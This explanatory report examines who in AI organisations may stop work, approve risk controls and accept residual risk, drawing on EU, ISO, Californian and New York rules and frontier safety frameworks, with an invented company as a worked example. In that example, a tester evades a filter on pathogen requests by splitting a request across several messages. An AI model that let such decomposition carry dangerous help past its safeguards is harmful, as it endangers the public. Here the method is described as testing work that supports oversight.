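# Who in an AI organisation can stop or change work and approve risk controls

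## What does it mean to have authority to stop work or approve a risk control?

Organisations that build artificial intelligence divide safety decisions among many people. An engineer chooses how to train a model, a tester judges whether a result counts as a failure, and an executive decides when the product goes on sale. At least one of them has stop authority, the recognised power to halt work or a release without first getting a superior's consent. Someone must also approve risk control measures, which are steps that reduce a risk or keep it within a limit, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a restriction on who may use a model.

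Both powers apply to quality-affecting work, which means any building, running or checking of an AI system that can change whether it meets its safety, legal or performance requirements. The phrase comes from older industries. For example, the 2003 edition of ISO 13485, the quality standard for makers of medical devices, required top management to define the relations among staff who "manage, perform and verify work affecting quality" (quoted in the blog post *Independence Matters*, 2011). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, a quality standard for makers of AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also publish safety frameworks, which are their own policies on severe risks and cover tests, safeguards and who makes decisions.

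### Responsibility, authority, accountability and independence

Authority is the recognised power to make a decision that others must follow. It differs from responsibility, which is the duty to carry out a task, and from accountability, which is the duty to answer for the outcome. Independence is freedom from pressure by those who gain from the work going ahead, and an organisation secures it through reporting lines, pay, tenure and access to information.

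A person can have one of these without the others. INFLIBNET's *Authority and Responsibility*, an Indian teaching text, describes a manager who must buy raw materials but may not commit the money to pay for them. The manager has the responsibility, and will have to answer if the materials never arrive, but lacks the authority. To extend the example, a finance officer who can refuse the payment has authority over it but no duty to keep the factory supplied. The director who delegated the buying does none of it and still answers to the owners for it. An outside auditor whom nobody at the factory can dismiss has independence, but can only report what went wrong.

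A person who delegates a task remains accountable for it. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) lets a manager delegate the execution of a process, but the manager remains accountable for the decisions, including any decision to accept a risk. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, sets a similar rule for a provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider can outsource roles but remains responsible for whether the outsourced work complies. The draft calls this duty "responsibility", but in the terms above it is accountability, so readers of standards need to check which meaning is intended.

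The nuclear industry has unusually concrete wording on independence. The eCFR's *Quality assurance organization*, a US rule for companies that store spent nuclear fuel, requires quality-assurance staff to report to managers who can shield them from cost and schedule considerations when these conflict with safety. The people in charge of the quality-assurance programme must also have direct access to the managers they need. Companies can choose how to structure the organisation, as long as the staff have the authority and freedom to identify problems and verify that they are fixed.

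### Who manages, who builds or runs, and who verifies

Managers set goals, budgets and dates. Engineers and operators build or run the system. Verifiers check the result. The draft of EN 18286 defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. Quality criteria reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, also distinguish between managing, performing and assessing work, and call for independent assessors to be free from line management.

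NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an older set of slides, gives the reason for the separation: "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". But the same slides allow an engineer who holds NASA's formal power of technical review to also serve as a project's systems engineering manager, if the local plan includes specific provisions for it.

Any of these groups can hold stop authority. According to slides on the US nuclear regulator's website (NRC, 2009), the quality programme for Fermi 3, a nuclear reactor planned in Michigan, has a section on the authority to stop work that covers the quality-assurance organisation and inspection staff. Safety+Health, an American trade magazine, describes stop-work authority more broadly, as a policy that lets every worker shut down operations in a hazardous condition. The magazine distinguishes this policy from the legal right to refuse dangerous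 work, which protects people who decline their own assignment but gives less protection to those who stop someone else's. A tester who wants to stop a release would be stopping other people's work, so the legal right gives them less protection.

### An invented company: Tarnbrook

The company Tarnbrook, its staff and its figures are invented. Tarnbrook has developed a large language model and will offer it to customers in five days. It also sells a tool, built on an earlier model, that ranks job applicants. EU law treats this use as high-risk.

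Pavel, an engineer, built a filter that reads each request to the new model and blocks those seeking help with making dangerous pathogens. Joan, a tester, finds she can get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces over several messages. She succeeds in 18 of 200 attempts, or 9%, and Tarnbrook's limit is 1%. Chance does not explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for her result is about 6% to 14%.

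Pavel expects to need three days to retrain the filter, and Joan needs another three for a full retest, but they have only five days. Both report to a manager who has promised the release date to customers. Imran has the authority to approve risk control measures and reports to Helen, the chief executive. Helen decides on releases and answers to a board of five, which can dismiss her. Tarnbrook has no written rule on whether Joan may halt a release herself.

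### Four decisions that people confuse

Everyone at Tarnbrook will ask "Can we ship?", but that question covers four decisions that require different evidence and may belong to different people.

Stopping work pauses it while people find out more. If Joan halts the release, she is saying only that the work should not continue while nobody knows whether a 9% failure rate is tolerable or how to repair the filter. A reasonable suspicion can be enough to justify a stop, because whoever imposed it can lift it the next morning.

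**Changing the work.** Retraining the filter is a change, and so is releasing the model to fifty vetted customers instead of the public. A scheduling decision can be a change too. Suppose the manager keeps to the planned date by cutting Joan's retest from three days to two. The model stays the same, but the company will know less about it. Under NASA's rules, cancelling a promised test counts as a proposal to waive or reset a requirement, and goes through the same formal procedure as accepting a risk. Resetting a safety requirement also goes through that procedure, even if the paperwork never records the risk as "accepted". By that standard, raising Tarnbrook's limit from 1% to 10% would be a decision to accept the risk.

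**Approving a risk control measure** means deciding whether that measure does its job. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to assign accountability and responsibility for this approval to a specific role, which at Tarnbrook is Imran's. The draft also distinguishes verification, which checks that a measure meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements themselves are adequate for the system's purpose. If Pavel's specification covered only requests made in a single message, his filter could pass verification but would fail validation, because real users can send several messages. An approver who looks only at whether the filter passed its test will miss this problem.

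**Accepting the residual risk.** Residual risk is what remains once the measures are in place. Even a repaired filter will let something through, and somebody must decide whether the company can accept that. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft companion standard, has separate clauses for verifying the measures, evaluating the residual risk, and evaluating the overall residual risk of the system. The overall evaluation can rule out a release even after every measure has been approved, since several small residual risks may add up to an unacceptable one. According to a summary of the process by the German electrotechnical association VDE, a system may not go on the market if the risk is not acceptable. However, the draft requires only that the provider set objective criteria and leaves the acceptable level to the provider, so Tarnbrook's 1% is its own choice.

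US government practice treats accepting a risk as a separate role. For federal information systems, this role belongs to an "authorizing official". NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this as a senior person who formally assumes responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk. NASA assigns each acceptance to an individual, not a committee, so that one person answers for it afterwards. For safety risks, that person must also be able to show that the organisation has done everything practical to remove or reduce them. Helen could hardly show this on day five if a sixth day would have been enough to repair the filter.

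At NASA, a manager who wants to accept a risk needs the agreement of a technical authority, an expert with a formally delegated power of review. The expert must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager is entitled to accept this kind of risk, and that the risk is acceptable. An expert who disagrees on any of these points must escalate the decision, which means passing it by a set route to the next level of management. If the risk is to people, their official spokesperson must also consent. The head of the agency is the spokesperson for the general public. Tarnbrook has no such spokesperson, although most of the people a pathogen would harm are not its customers.

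Keeping the decisions separate makes it easier to tell later what happened. For example, Imran may refuse to approve the filter, and Helen may release the model anyway. Her decision is an override, which means a decision by a higher level to proceed despite a stop or a refused sign-off. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named role, without which the work may not proceed. If the company's records show only that "leadership approved the launch", nobody can tell whether Imran judged the filter adequate or Helen went ahead without his approval.

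### Where a model can be stopped

A model passes through six broad stages, and the act that stops it differs at each.

| Stage | What can stop | How | What the stop costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting material, or feeding a dataset into training | Switch off the collection software; withdraw access to the dataset | Staff time and some delay; far more if the flaw surfaces after training |
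| Training | The run that sets the model's parameters | Save a checkpoint (a stored copy of the parameters) and end the job on the computing cluster | Idle chips, plus any work since the last checkpoint |
| Testing | A hazardous test, or the whole test campaign | Disconnect the test machines from the network; shut down the test copy of the model | Lost evidence about the model's risks |
| Internal use | Staff and automated agents working with the model | Revoke access credentials; end the agents' running jobs | Slower engineering and research |
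| Release | The launch to customers or the public | Withhold the sign-off; keep the public service switched off; keep the parameters private | A missed date, lost revenue, ground lost to competitors |
| Operation | A feature, a customer's access or the whole service | Disable the feature; return users to an older model; shut the service down | Broken customer software and breached contracts |

Pausing a training run can cost a lot of money, but little relative to the run's total cost. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. If the company can find no other use for the chips, a pause costs $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 a day. With hourly checkpoints, an abrupt halt also wastes at most one hour of computing, worth another $20,000. A one-day pause therefore adds less than 2% to the cost of a sixty-day run, which is $28.8 million. But abandoning the run,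 or restarting it because the data were bad, can cost everything spent so far.

Unlike stopping other work, stopping testing can leave people less safe. It is sensible to stop a test that might itself do damage, but stopping the tests without postponing the release amounts to accepting a risk that nobody has measured.

The stages also differ in what happens if nobody acts. A training run continues until someone ends it, so an engineer who is worried about it has to act. A release that requires a sign-off waits until someone gives it, so the people who want to launch have to seek approval. A company can make people seek approval at any stage by requiring a sign-off, for instance before staff may use a new model internally.

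Recognised authority to stop work is of little use without the technical means to do it, and different people often hold the two. The person entitled to halt a release may have no account on the system that launches it, while the engineer on duty could switch the model off in a minute but has no authority to do so. A workable stop needs either one person with both or a rule that whoever has the technical means must act when the person with authority asks.

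Tarnbrook will run the model on its own servers, so it could still withdraw the model after launch, but doing so would break whatever its customers had built on it. If it published the parameters for anyone to download, it could take down its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines.

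## What do laws and standards require?

Tarnbrook's two products fall under different parts of the EU's AI Act. The tool that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system. The large language model is a general-purpose AI model, and if it is powerful enough, Tarnbrook must assess and reduce the severe risks it poses. Both sets of rules lead a company to decide who is responsible for safety work, and standards bodies and regulators have added detail on how to do so. All of this gives little help to a tester in Joan's position, because most of the rules require the company to assign duties but let it decide whether anyone below the chief executive may halt a release.

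### Article 17 of the AI Act

Providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for keeping their products within the law. Article 17 lists thirteen things the system must contain. The last, point (m), is an accountability framework "setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for the other twelve, which include design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the handling of modifications.

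Point (m) does not mention authority or independence. Tarnbrook could draw up a chart that makes Joan responsible for testing, her manager for the schedule and Imran for risk control, and still have no rule for what happens when Joan's test result conflicts with the schedule. A regulator might find such a framework weak, but the wording of point (m) would not require Tarnbrook to let Joan stop any work.

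Elsewhere the Act does require providers to stop or correct a system, but it does not name the person who should do so. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a system on the market breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 9 requires risk management measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgement.

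The Act is more specific about customers. Article 14 requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing its use can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give those people the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter whose employer assigns her to oversee Tarnbrook's tool will therefore have a clearer legal basis for halting it than Joan has for halting its release.

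### Clause 5.3 of EN 18286

EN 18286:2026, the European quality standard for providers of high-risk AI systems, turns Article 17 into more detailed requirements. Its clause 5.3 covers roles, responsibilities and authorities. The account of that clause below follows the October 2025 draft, which is available in full on the Greek standards site, not the final text. Standards bodies sell the final text; Estonia's, EVS (2026), charges €32.24. The sales page for the British edition, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), lists roles and authorities among the topics but does not give the wording. The sample on a reseller's page, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), comes from the same draft.

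The drafters changed the standard after that date. In July 2026 three staff of BSI, the British standards and certification company, presented a clause-by-clause analysis of it. Their slides, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), refer to clauses 7.4, 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, which are not in the October draft. Clause 5.3 kept its number, but its wording may have changed.

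In the draft, top management means the person or group that directs and controls the organisation at the highest level. Clause 5.3 requires top management to give others responsibility and authority for tasks that include ensuring that the quality management system conforms to the standard, reporting on its performance, and ensuring that risk management addresses health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also define who has decision-making authority for every AI system the quality management system covers, and record which roles its staff must consult or inform.

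Clause 5.1 of CEN-CENELEC's draft still requires top management to establish the quality policy, make resources available and ensure that people in other roles can do their work effectively. If Joan's manager kept cutting her tests short, she could argue that top management had failed in the last of these duties. The draft also lists time among the resources that a provider must consider. But it has no explicit counterpart to NASA's rule that a manager who delegates a process remains accountable for the decisions. Its rule on outsourcing leaves accountability for outsourced work with the company, not with a particular executive.

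"Top management" can also be less senior than it sounds. If the quality management system covers only part of an organisation, the term means the people who run that part. Tarnbrook could limit its system to the hiring tool, in which case the head of that business would count as top management under the standard, and Helen and the board might have no role in the system.

### The role that approves risk control measures

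The draft requires a specific role to approve risk control measures and oversee the implementation of the risk management system, so Imran would do both for the hiring tool. The requirement to name this role is the draft's firmest rule on decision-making, because an auditor can ask who holds it and expect one answer.

Clause 5.3 makes Imran answerable for the approval but does not expressly give him power over anyone. It uses the words "accountability and responsibility" for his role, whereas it uses "responsibility and authority" when assigning other tasks. A power to approve implies a power to refuse, but the clause does not require work to wait until he has approved, or prevent Helen from overruling him.

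The clause also has no rule on independence, so the same person could hold this role and run the product, with a bonus that depends on the launch date. It generally allows roles to be outsourced and doesn't exclude this one, so Tarnbrook could in principle hire a consultant to approve its measures. The companion standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, covers the steps of risk control and was still a draft in May 2026.

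### What the draft gives to other staff

Clause 5.3 of the October draft gives ordinary staff no power to intervene, so Joan would have to rely on provisions in other clauses. People whose work affects the provider's quality objectives must be competent, and those working within the quality management system must know the implications of not meeting its requirements. Test plans must contain numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting results, so Joan could at least point to a documented limit that the product had missed. The provider must also complete validation before the system goes on the market.

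The draft suggests a process for reporting concerns, with confidentiality, protection from reprisals and a way to escalate concerns to management. But it says the provider "can" set one up, which in standards means the process is possible, not required. Even if the process exists, Joan can use it to report a problem, but her report does not by itself stop the launch.

The provider must also review the consequences of planned and unintended changes to an AI system and act on any risk that it had not previously documented and accepted. The clause on changes does not specify who approves them. The draft is stricter about changes to documents, which need approval from the function that originally approved the document or from another designated function with access to the relevant background. Tarnbrook would therefore need a designated approver to amend its test procedure, but it could decide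 who approves a change to the model.

In the draft, "quality" means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ordinary quality management, it includes what customers want. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the drafting, notes that the draft's meaning surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems. The draft's definition helps Joan when she objects that the hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, because age discrimination is a matter of fundamental rights. It does not help much if she objects to a harm that the Act does not regulate.

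Anyone who buys the final text should therefore check whether clause 5.3 gives authority or autonomy to the staff who manage, perform and verify the work, whether it states that top management stays accountable for what it delegates, and whether it now gives the approving role authority as well as responsibility. Older quality standards contain examples of such wording.

### Where the older wording came from

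The 1994 edition of ISO 9001, the general quality standard used across industry, required a company to define the responsibility, authority and interrelation of staff who manage, perform and verify work affecting quality. This applied especially to staff who needed the "organizational freedom and authority" to start action to prevent defects, record problems, propose solutions through set channels and check that the solutions were carried out. It also applied especially to those who needed to control further processing, delivery or installation of a defective product until the fault was corrected.

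That last power is close to stop authority. Pavel's filter failed Joan's test, so under the 1994 standard it would be a nonconforming product. Somebody would need the freedom and authority to keep it from customers until Pavel had repaired it. To comply, a company had to give someone this power, but the standard did not require that person to be the tester, and it contained no procedure for a chief executive who disagreed.

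ISO removed this list from the 2000 edition. The 2015 edition requires top management to ensure that people in relevant roles have and understand their responsibilities and authorities. A separate clause bars a company from releasing a product to the customer until it has completed the planned checks, unless "a relevant authority" approves an exception. The company must be able to trace who authorised the release. The emphasis moved from staff's freedom to hold a product back to approving and recording its release.

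Medical device rules kept more of the old wording. The former US rule, in force from 1997, required each manufacturer to give staff who "manage, perform, and assess work affecting quality" the "independence and authority necessary to perform these tasks". On 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration replaced it with a rule that incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. That standard has almost the same sentence, with "verify" in place of "assess", and puts the duty on top management. American device makers therefore still have a legal duty to give staff who verify this work independence and authority.

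How much authority is "necessary" remains open, so a device company could decide that a tester needs only the power to fail a test and that a quality director should decide whether to stop shipment. ISO 13485 does require the company to record who authorised each release. The company must also record who authorised any "concession" (formal permission to use a defective product), and the product must still meet the law. The October draft of EN 18286 has no equivalent requirement to record who authorised a release.

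Testing laboratories work under a related standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An unofficial restatement of it, *5 Structural requirements*, includes a duty to specify the authority of all personnel who "manage, perform, or verify work" affecting results. The standard's clause on faulty work is more useful here. It requires a procedure for halting work and withholding reports where necessary, and the laboratory must define who may authorise the work to resume. At a company like Tarnbrook, such a rule would prevent a common dispute, in which Joan halts a release in the evening and a colleague restarts it overnight because nobody has said who may lift the halt.

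The October draft leaves out ISO 13485's sentence on independence, possibly because the drafters based only the product clauses on that standard. Naderi and colleagues divide EN 18286 into two layers. The clauses on product development and operation resemble ISO 13485 and European product law, while the clauses on management, including clause 5, are closest to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The draft itself describes its clause on top management's duties as a modified version of the one in ISO/IEC 42001. The slides do not discuss the missing sentence directly.

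### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists the assignment of roles among the standard's key topics. Like EN 18286, the standard requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities. The two compulsory responsibilities are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on the system's performance, neither of which involves stopping work.

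The international standard is more explicit about accepting risk than clause 5.3 of the European draft. It requires the organisation to obtain approval from "designated management" for its plan to treat AI risks and for accepting the residual risks. These are two of the decisions that people at Tarnbrook confuse. The standard allows the same managers to make both, and it doesn't prevent Helen from designating herself.

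The international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also contains a control on reporting concerns, which the October draft adapted. Controls are measures listed in an annex, and an organisation may leave one out if it justifies the omission. A certified company may therefore have a channel for concerns or a documented reason for not having one. The European draft instead made the process optional by using the word "can".

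Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the legal benefit of EN 18286. According to Smith, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act, and the drafters wrote a new one. They could not let a provider choose from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, because a standard that supports the Act may not leave such choices to the provider. The two are easy to confuse because Europe has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard too, and EVS lists its edition as valid from April 2026. Naderi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a test of whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, and EN 18286 as a test of whether each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life.

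### The legal effect of EN 18286

CEN-CENELEC circulated the draft for public comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. National members approved the standard in a vote that closed in June, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal of the European Union published a Commission decision citing it. The Commission cites a standard only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

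Citation gives a provider that follows the standard a presumption of conformity. This means a regulator must assume that the provider meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers, unless it has evidence otherwise. CEN-CENELEC presents this as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17.

The standard remains voluntary. A provider may use other standards or its own methods, but must document and justify them. If the final text strengthens clause 5.3 by giving testers the authority to intervene, and Tarnbrook ignores the clause, it would lose the presumption of conformity for its accountability framework. It would not automatically breach the Act, because Article 17 requires only a framework of responsibilities. If Joan showed that Tarnbrook had departed from the standard, Tarnbrook could answer that it had complied with the law in another way.

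Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard, sets the limits of the presumption. In the October draft, it matches Article 17(1)(m) to clauses 5.3.1 to 5.3.3, which include the role that approves risk control measures. The table omits clause 5.3.4, which allows roles to be outsourced, and the optional process for reporting concerns. It also marks Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt their quality system to their size, as "not covered". A small company that merges several roles therefore cannot rely on the standard to show that doing so is lawful.

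High-risk duties begin later than the Act first planned. Naderi and colleagues give the extended dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. The December date applies to Tarnbrook's hiring tool. The Act as adopted exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the maximum is lower for small companies.

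For most uses in Annex III, no outsider will check the accountability framework before the product goes on sale. The provider assesses its own quality management system, although Smith identifies biometric identification as the case that can require an independent assessor, known as a notified body. BSI claims in its slides that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. Article 43 of the Act does not support this claim, and BSI sells such assessments. At Tarnbrook, the managers whose decisions Joan might want to stop will decide whether the framework gives her enough authority.

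### The EU Code of Practice for frontier models

The language model comes under a separate chapter of the Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If Tarnbrook trained its model for sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total would be 10,000 × 5.2 million × 4 × 10^14, or roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold.

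Article 55 then requires Tarnbrook to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It contains no rule on who makes these decisions. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta declined.

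Commitment 8 of that chapter is about allocating responsibility. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must define four responsibilities across all levels of the organisation.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Where the Code suggests placing it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another independent body |
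| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk processes and checking on them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Advising the board or another independent body on whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assessors where appropriate |

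The division resembles the three lines model of corporate risk management, which separates the people who take a risk from those who monitor it and those who audit both groups. The placements in the right-hand column are optional, but a signatory that adopts them all can presume it has fulfilled the measure. A signatory that prefers another structure has to justify it. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

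The Code requires more independence than the October draft of EN 18286. The executive who monitors risk must not also run the business that creates it. Imran could take this position if he sits among Tarnbrook's senior executives and has no responsibility for research or sales. But the Code deliberately gives ownership of the risk to the people who run research and products, following the principle, familiar from banking, that those who create a risk should have to manage it and answer for it. The drawback is that the head of product, who gains most from a launch, also manages its risks, while the monitoring executive has no stated power to block the launch.

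Measure 8.2 requires management to ensure that people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team cannot test a large model without chips that the product team also wants. If Joan needs three days of computing for her retest and engineers have reserved the cluster for the next model, she may be unable to do the testing she is responsible for.

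Measure 8.3 of the Code covers risk culture and gives examples of a healthy one. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and pay and independence discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys can show whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The Code also covers reporting channels and retaliation, which belong with the rules on whistleblowers. These are indicators, so one poor survey result does not necessarily mean a company has broken its commitment, but they give the AI Office something concrete to ask about.

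Commitment 4 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take appropriate action, such as adding safeguards, or withholding or withdrawing the model. This obligation falls on the company, and the Code does not specify whether the board, the chief executive or the monitoring executive makes the determination. But the signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibilities, and explain to the AI Office how it decided to proceed, so a release against Imran's advice should be harder to hide.

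### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Tarnbrook's 2 × 10^25 operations are a fifth of California's threshold, so the law would not apply to it, although the EU's rules do.

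SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risk. This is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out these processes. SB 53 does not prescribe those practices, so a company may give the final decision to its chief executive, a committee or an engineer.

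The duty to comply makes the company's own rules legally binding. If its published framework requires the head of safety to approve every release, and the chief executive releases a model without that approval, the company has breached that duty, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duty also gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, because specific commitments are easier to breach. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the justification for it within 30 days.

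New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required it to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments, which brought it close to the Californian law and set 1 January 2027 as its starting date. The amended Act relies on a published framework describing the developer's governance practices. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials in that office can ask who approved a release, but the company still decides who has the authority to approve one.

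### When managers contest a stop

Suppose Joan reports that the product has failed its test and asks for a halt, Imran refuses to approve the safeguard, and Helen releases the product anyway. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to Helen's override, assuming the rules cover the product.

| Rules | Would Helen's override breach them? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17(1)(m) | Not by itself, if Tarnbrook has a framework of responsibilities; the release may breach other articles if the system is unsafe |
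| EN 18286, October 2025 draft | Arguably, because the role responsible for approving risk control measures has not approved this one; Joan's objection alone would not be enough |
| ISO 13485 | Possibly, if Helen denied Joan the independence her task needs; a documented concession could permit the release if the product still met the law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, if Helen is the designated manager who accepts residual risk |
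| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the company has not determined that the risk is acceptable; the Code does not reserve that decision for Imran |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the published framework makes Joan's test or Imran's approval a condition of release |

The EU rules and the two state laws could all lead to a penalty after a dangerous release, which may make Helen more careful. But none of them settles the argument when it happens. A lawyer could tell Helen that Imran's refusal creates a serious legal risk, and she could still accept that risk along with the others.

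They also leave open what happens while the argument continues. Joan halts the release on Monday, and Helen wants two days to consider it. If the launch stays on hold until Helen decides, it is delayed by two days. If it proceeds in the meantime, customers will be using the model before anyone has answered Joan. EN 18286's draft recommends an internal escalation process for serious incidents, but an incident is serious under the draft only once someone or something has suffered harm, and Joan is objecting to a failed test before any harm has occurred.

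Tarnbrook could settle the matter with a short rule stating who may halt a release and on what evidence, whether the halt stands during escalation, who may lift it, and who must sign an override and give reasons. All these laws and standards would allow such a rule. If Tarnbrook grew large enough to come under SB 53 and put the rule in its published framework, Helen would expose the company to a penalty by ignoring it.

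## Who decides at the leading AI developers?

The law leaves these choices to the company, so Joan's chances at a real developer would depend mostly on that developer's safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have each published one. Five questions show how a framework divides power: who recommends, who decides, who can stop or delay the work, who can override the decision, and who learns of it.

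Anthropic and OpenAI give the most detail about who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides alone after taking advice, but a committee of its parent nonprofit's board can halt a release.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its released models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. Staff specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

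Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts, checks that the work has enough resources and settles questions of interpretation. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role in October 2024.

The policy gives the decision to both people, so either can apparently block it by withholding approval. It has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss the officer, or how long the appointment lasts. If Tarnbrook adopted the same rule, Helen could not proceed without Imran's approval, but she might be able to replace him with someone more willing to give it.

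A senior scientist understands the models and has the standing to argue with a chief executive. But someone who leads research also has an interest in continuing it. The structure suggested in the EU Code of Practice would avoid this conflict.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. They receive the decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism. The policy does not expressly allow either body to reverse the decision, but the board could presumably overrule the two officers through its general power under company law to supervise management.

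Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Staff may have used the model for weeks by then. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made certain decisions about internal use and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

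Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the company's justification for going ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that its own models look less risky when set against the dangers that other companies' models unavoidably pose.

Suppose five companies together create a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each contributes 0.4 percentage points. Any one of them could argue that its withdrawal would still leave a risk of 1.6%. This argument needs a check because if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 2%.

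The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation, so one of the two people who approve a report may also decide whether it needs approval from the board and the Trust. The trustees would have some chance of noticing a mistake, because the report must explain how comparisons with competitors affected Anthropic's assessment if the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk.

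### The end of the unilateral pause commitment

Until February 2026, the policy placed a firmer limit on what these officers could approve. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on competitors doing the same, but Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor's poorly protected model had already raised the risk.

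Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy gives a more specific reason, a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

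The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

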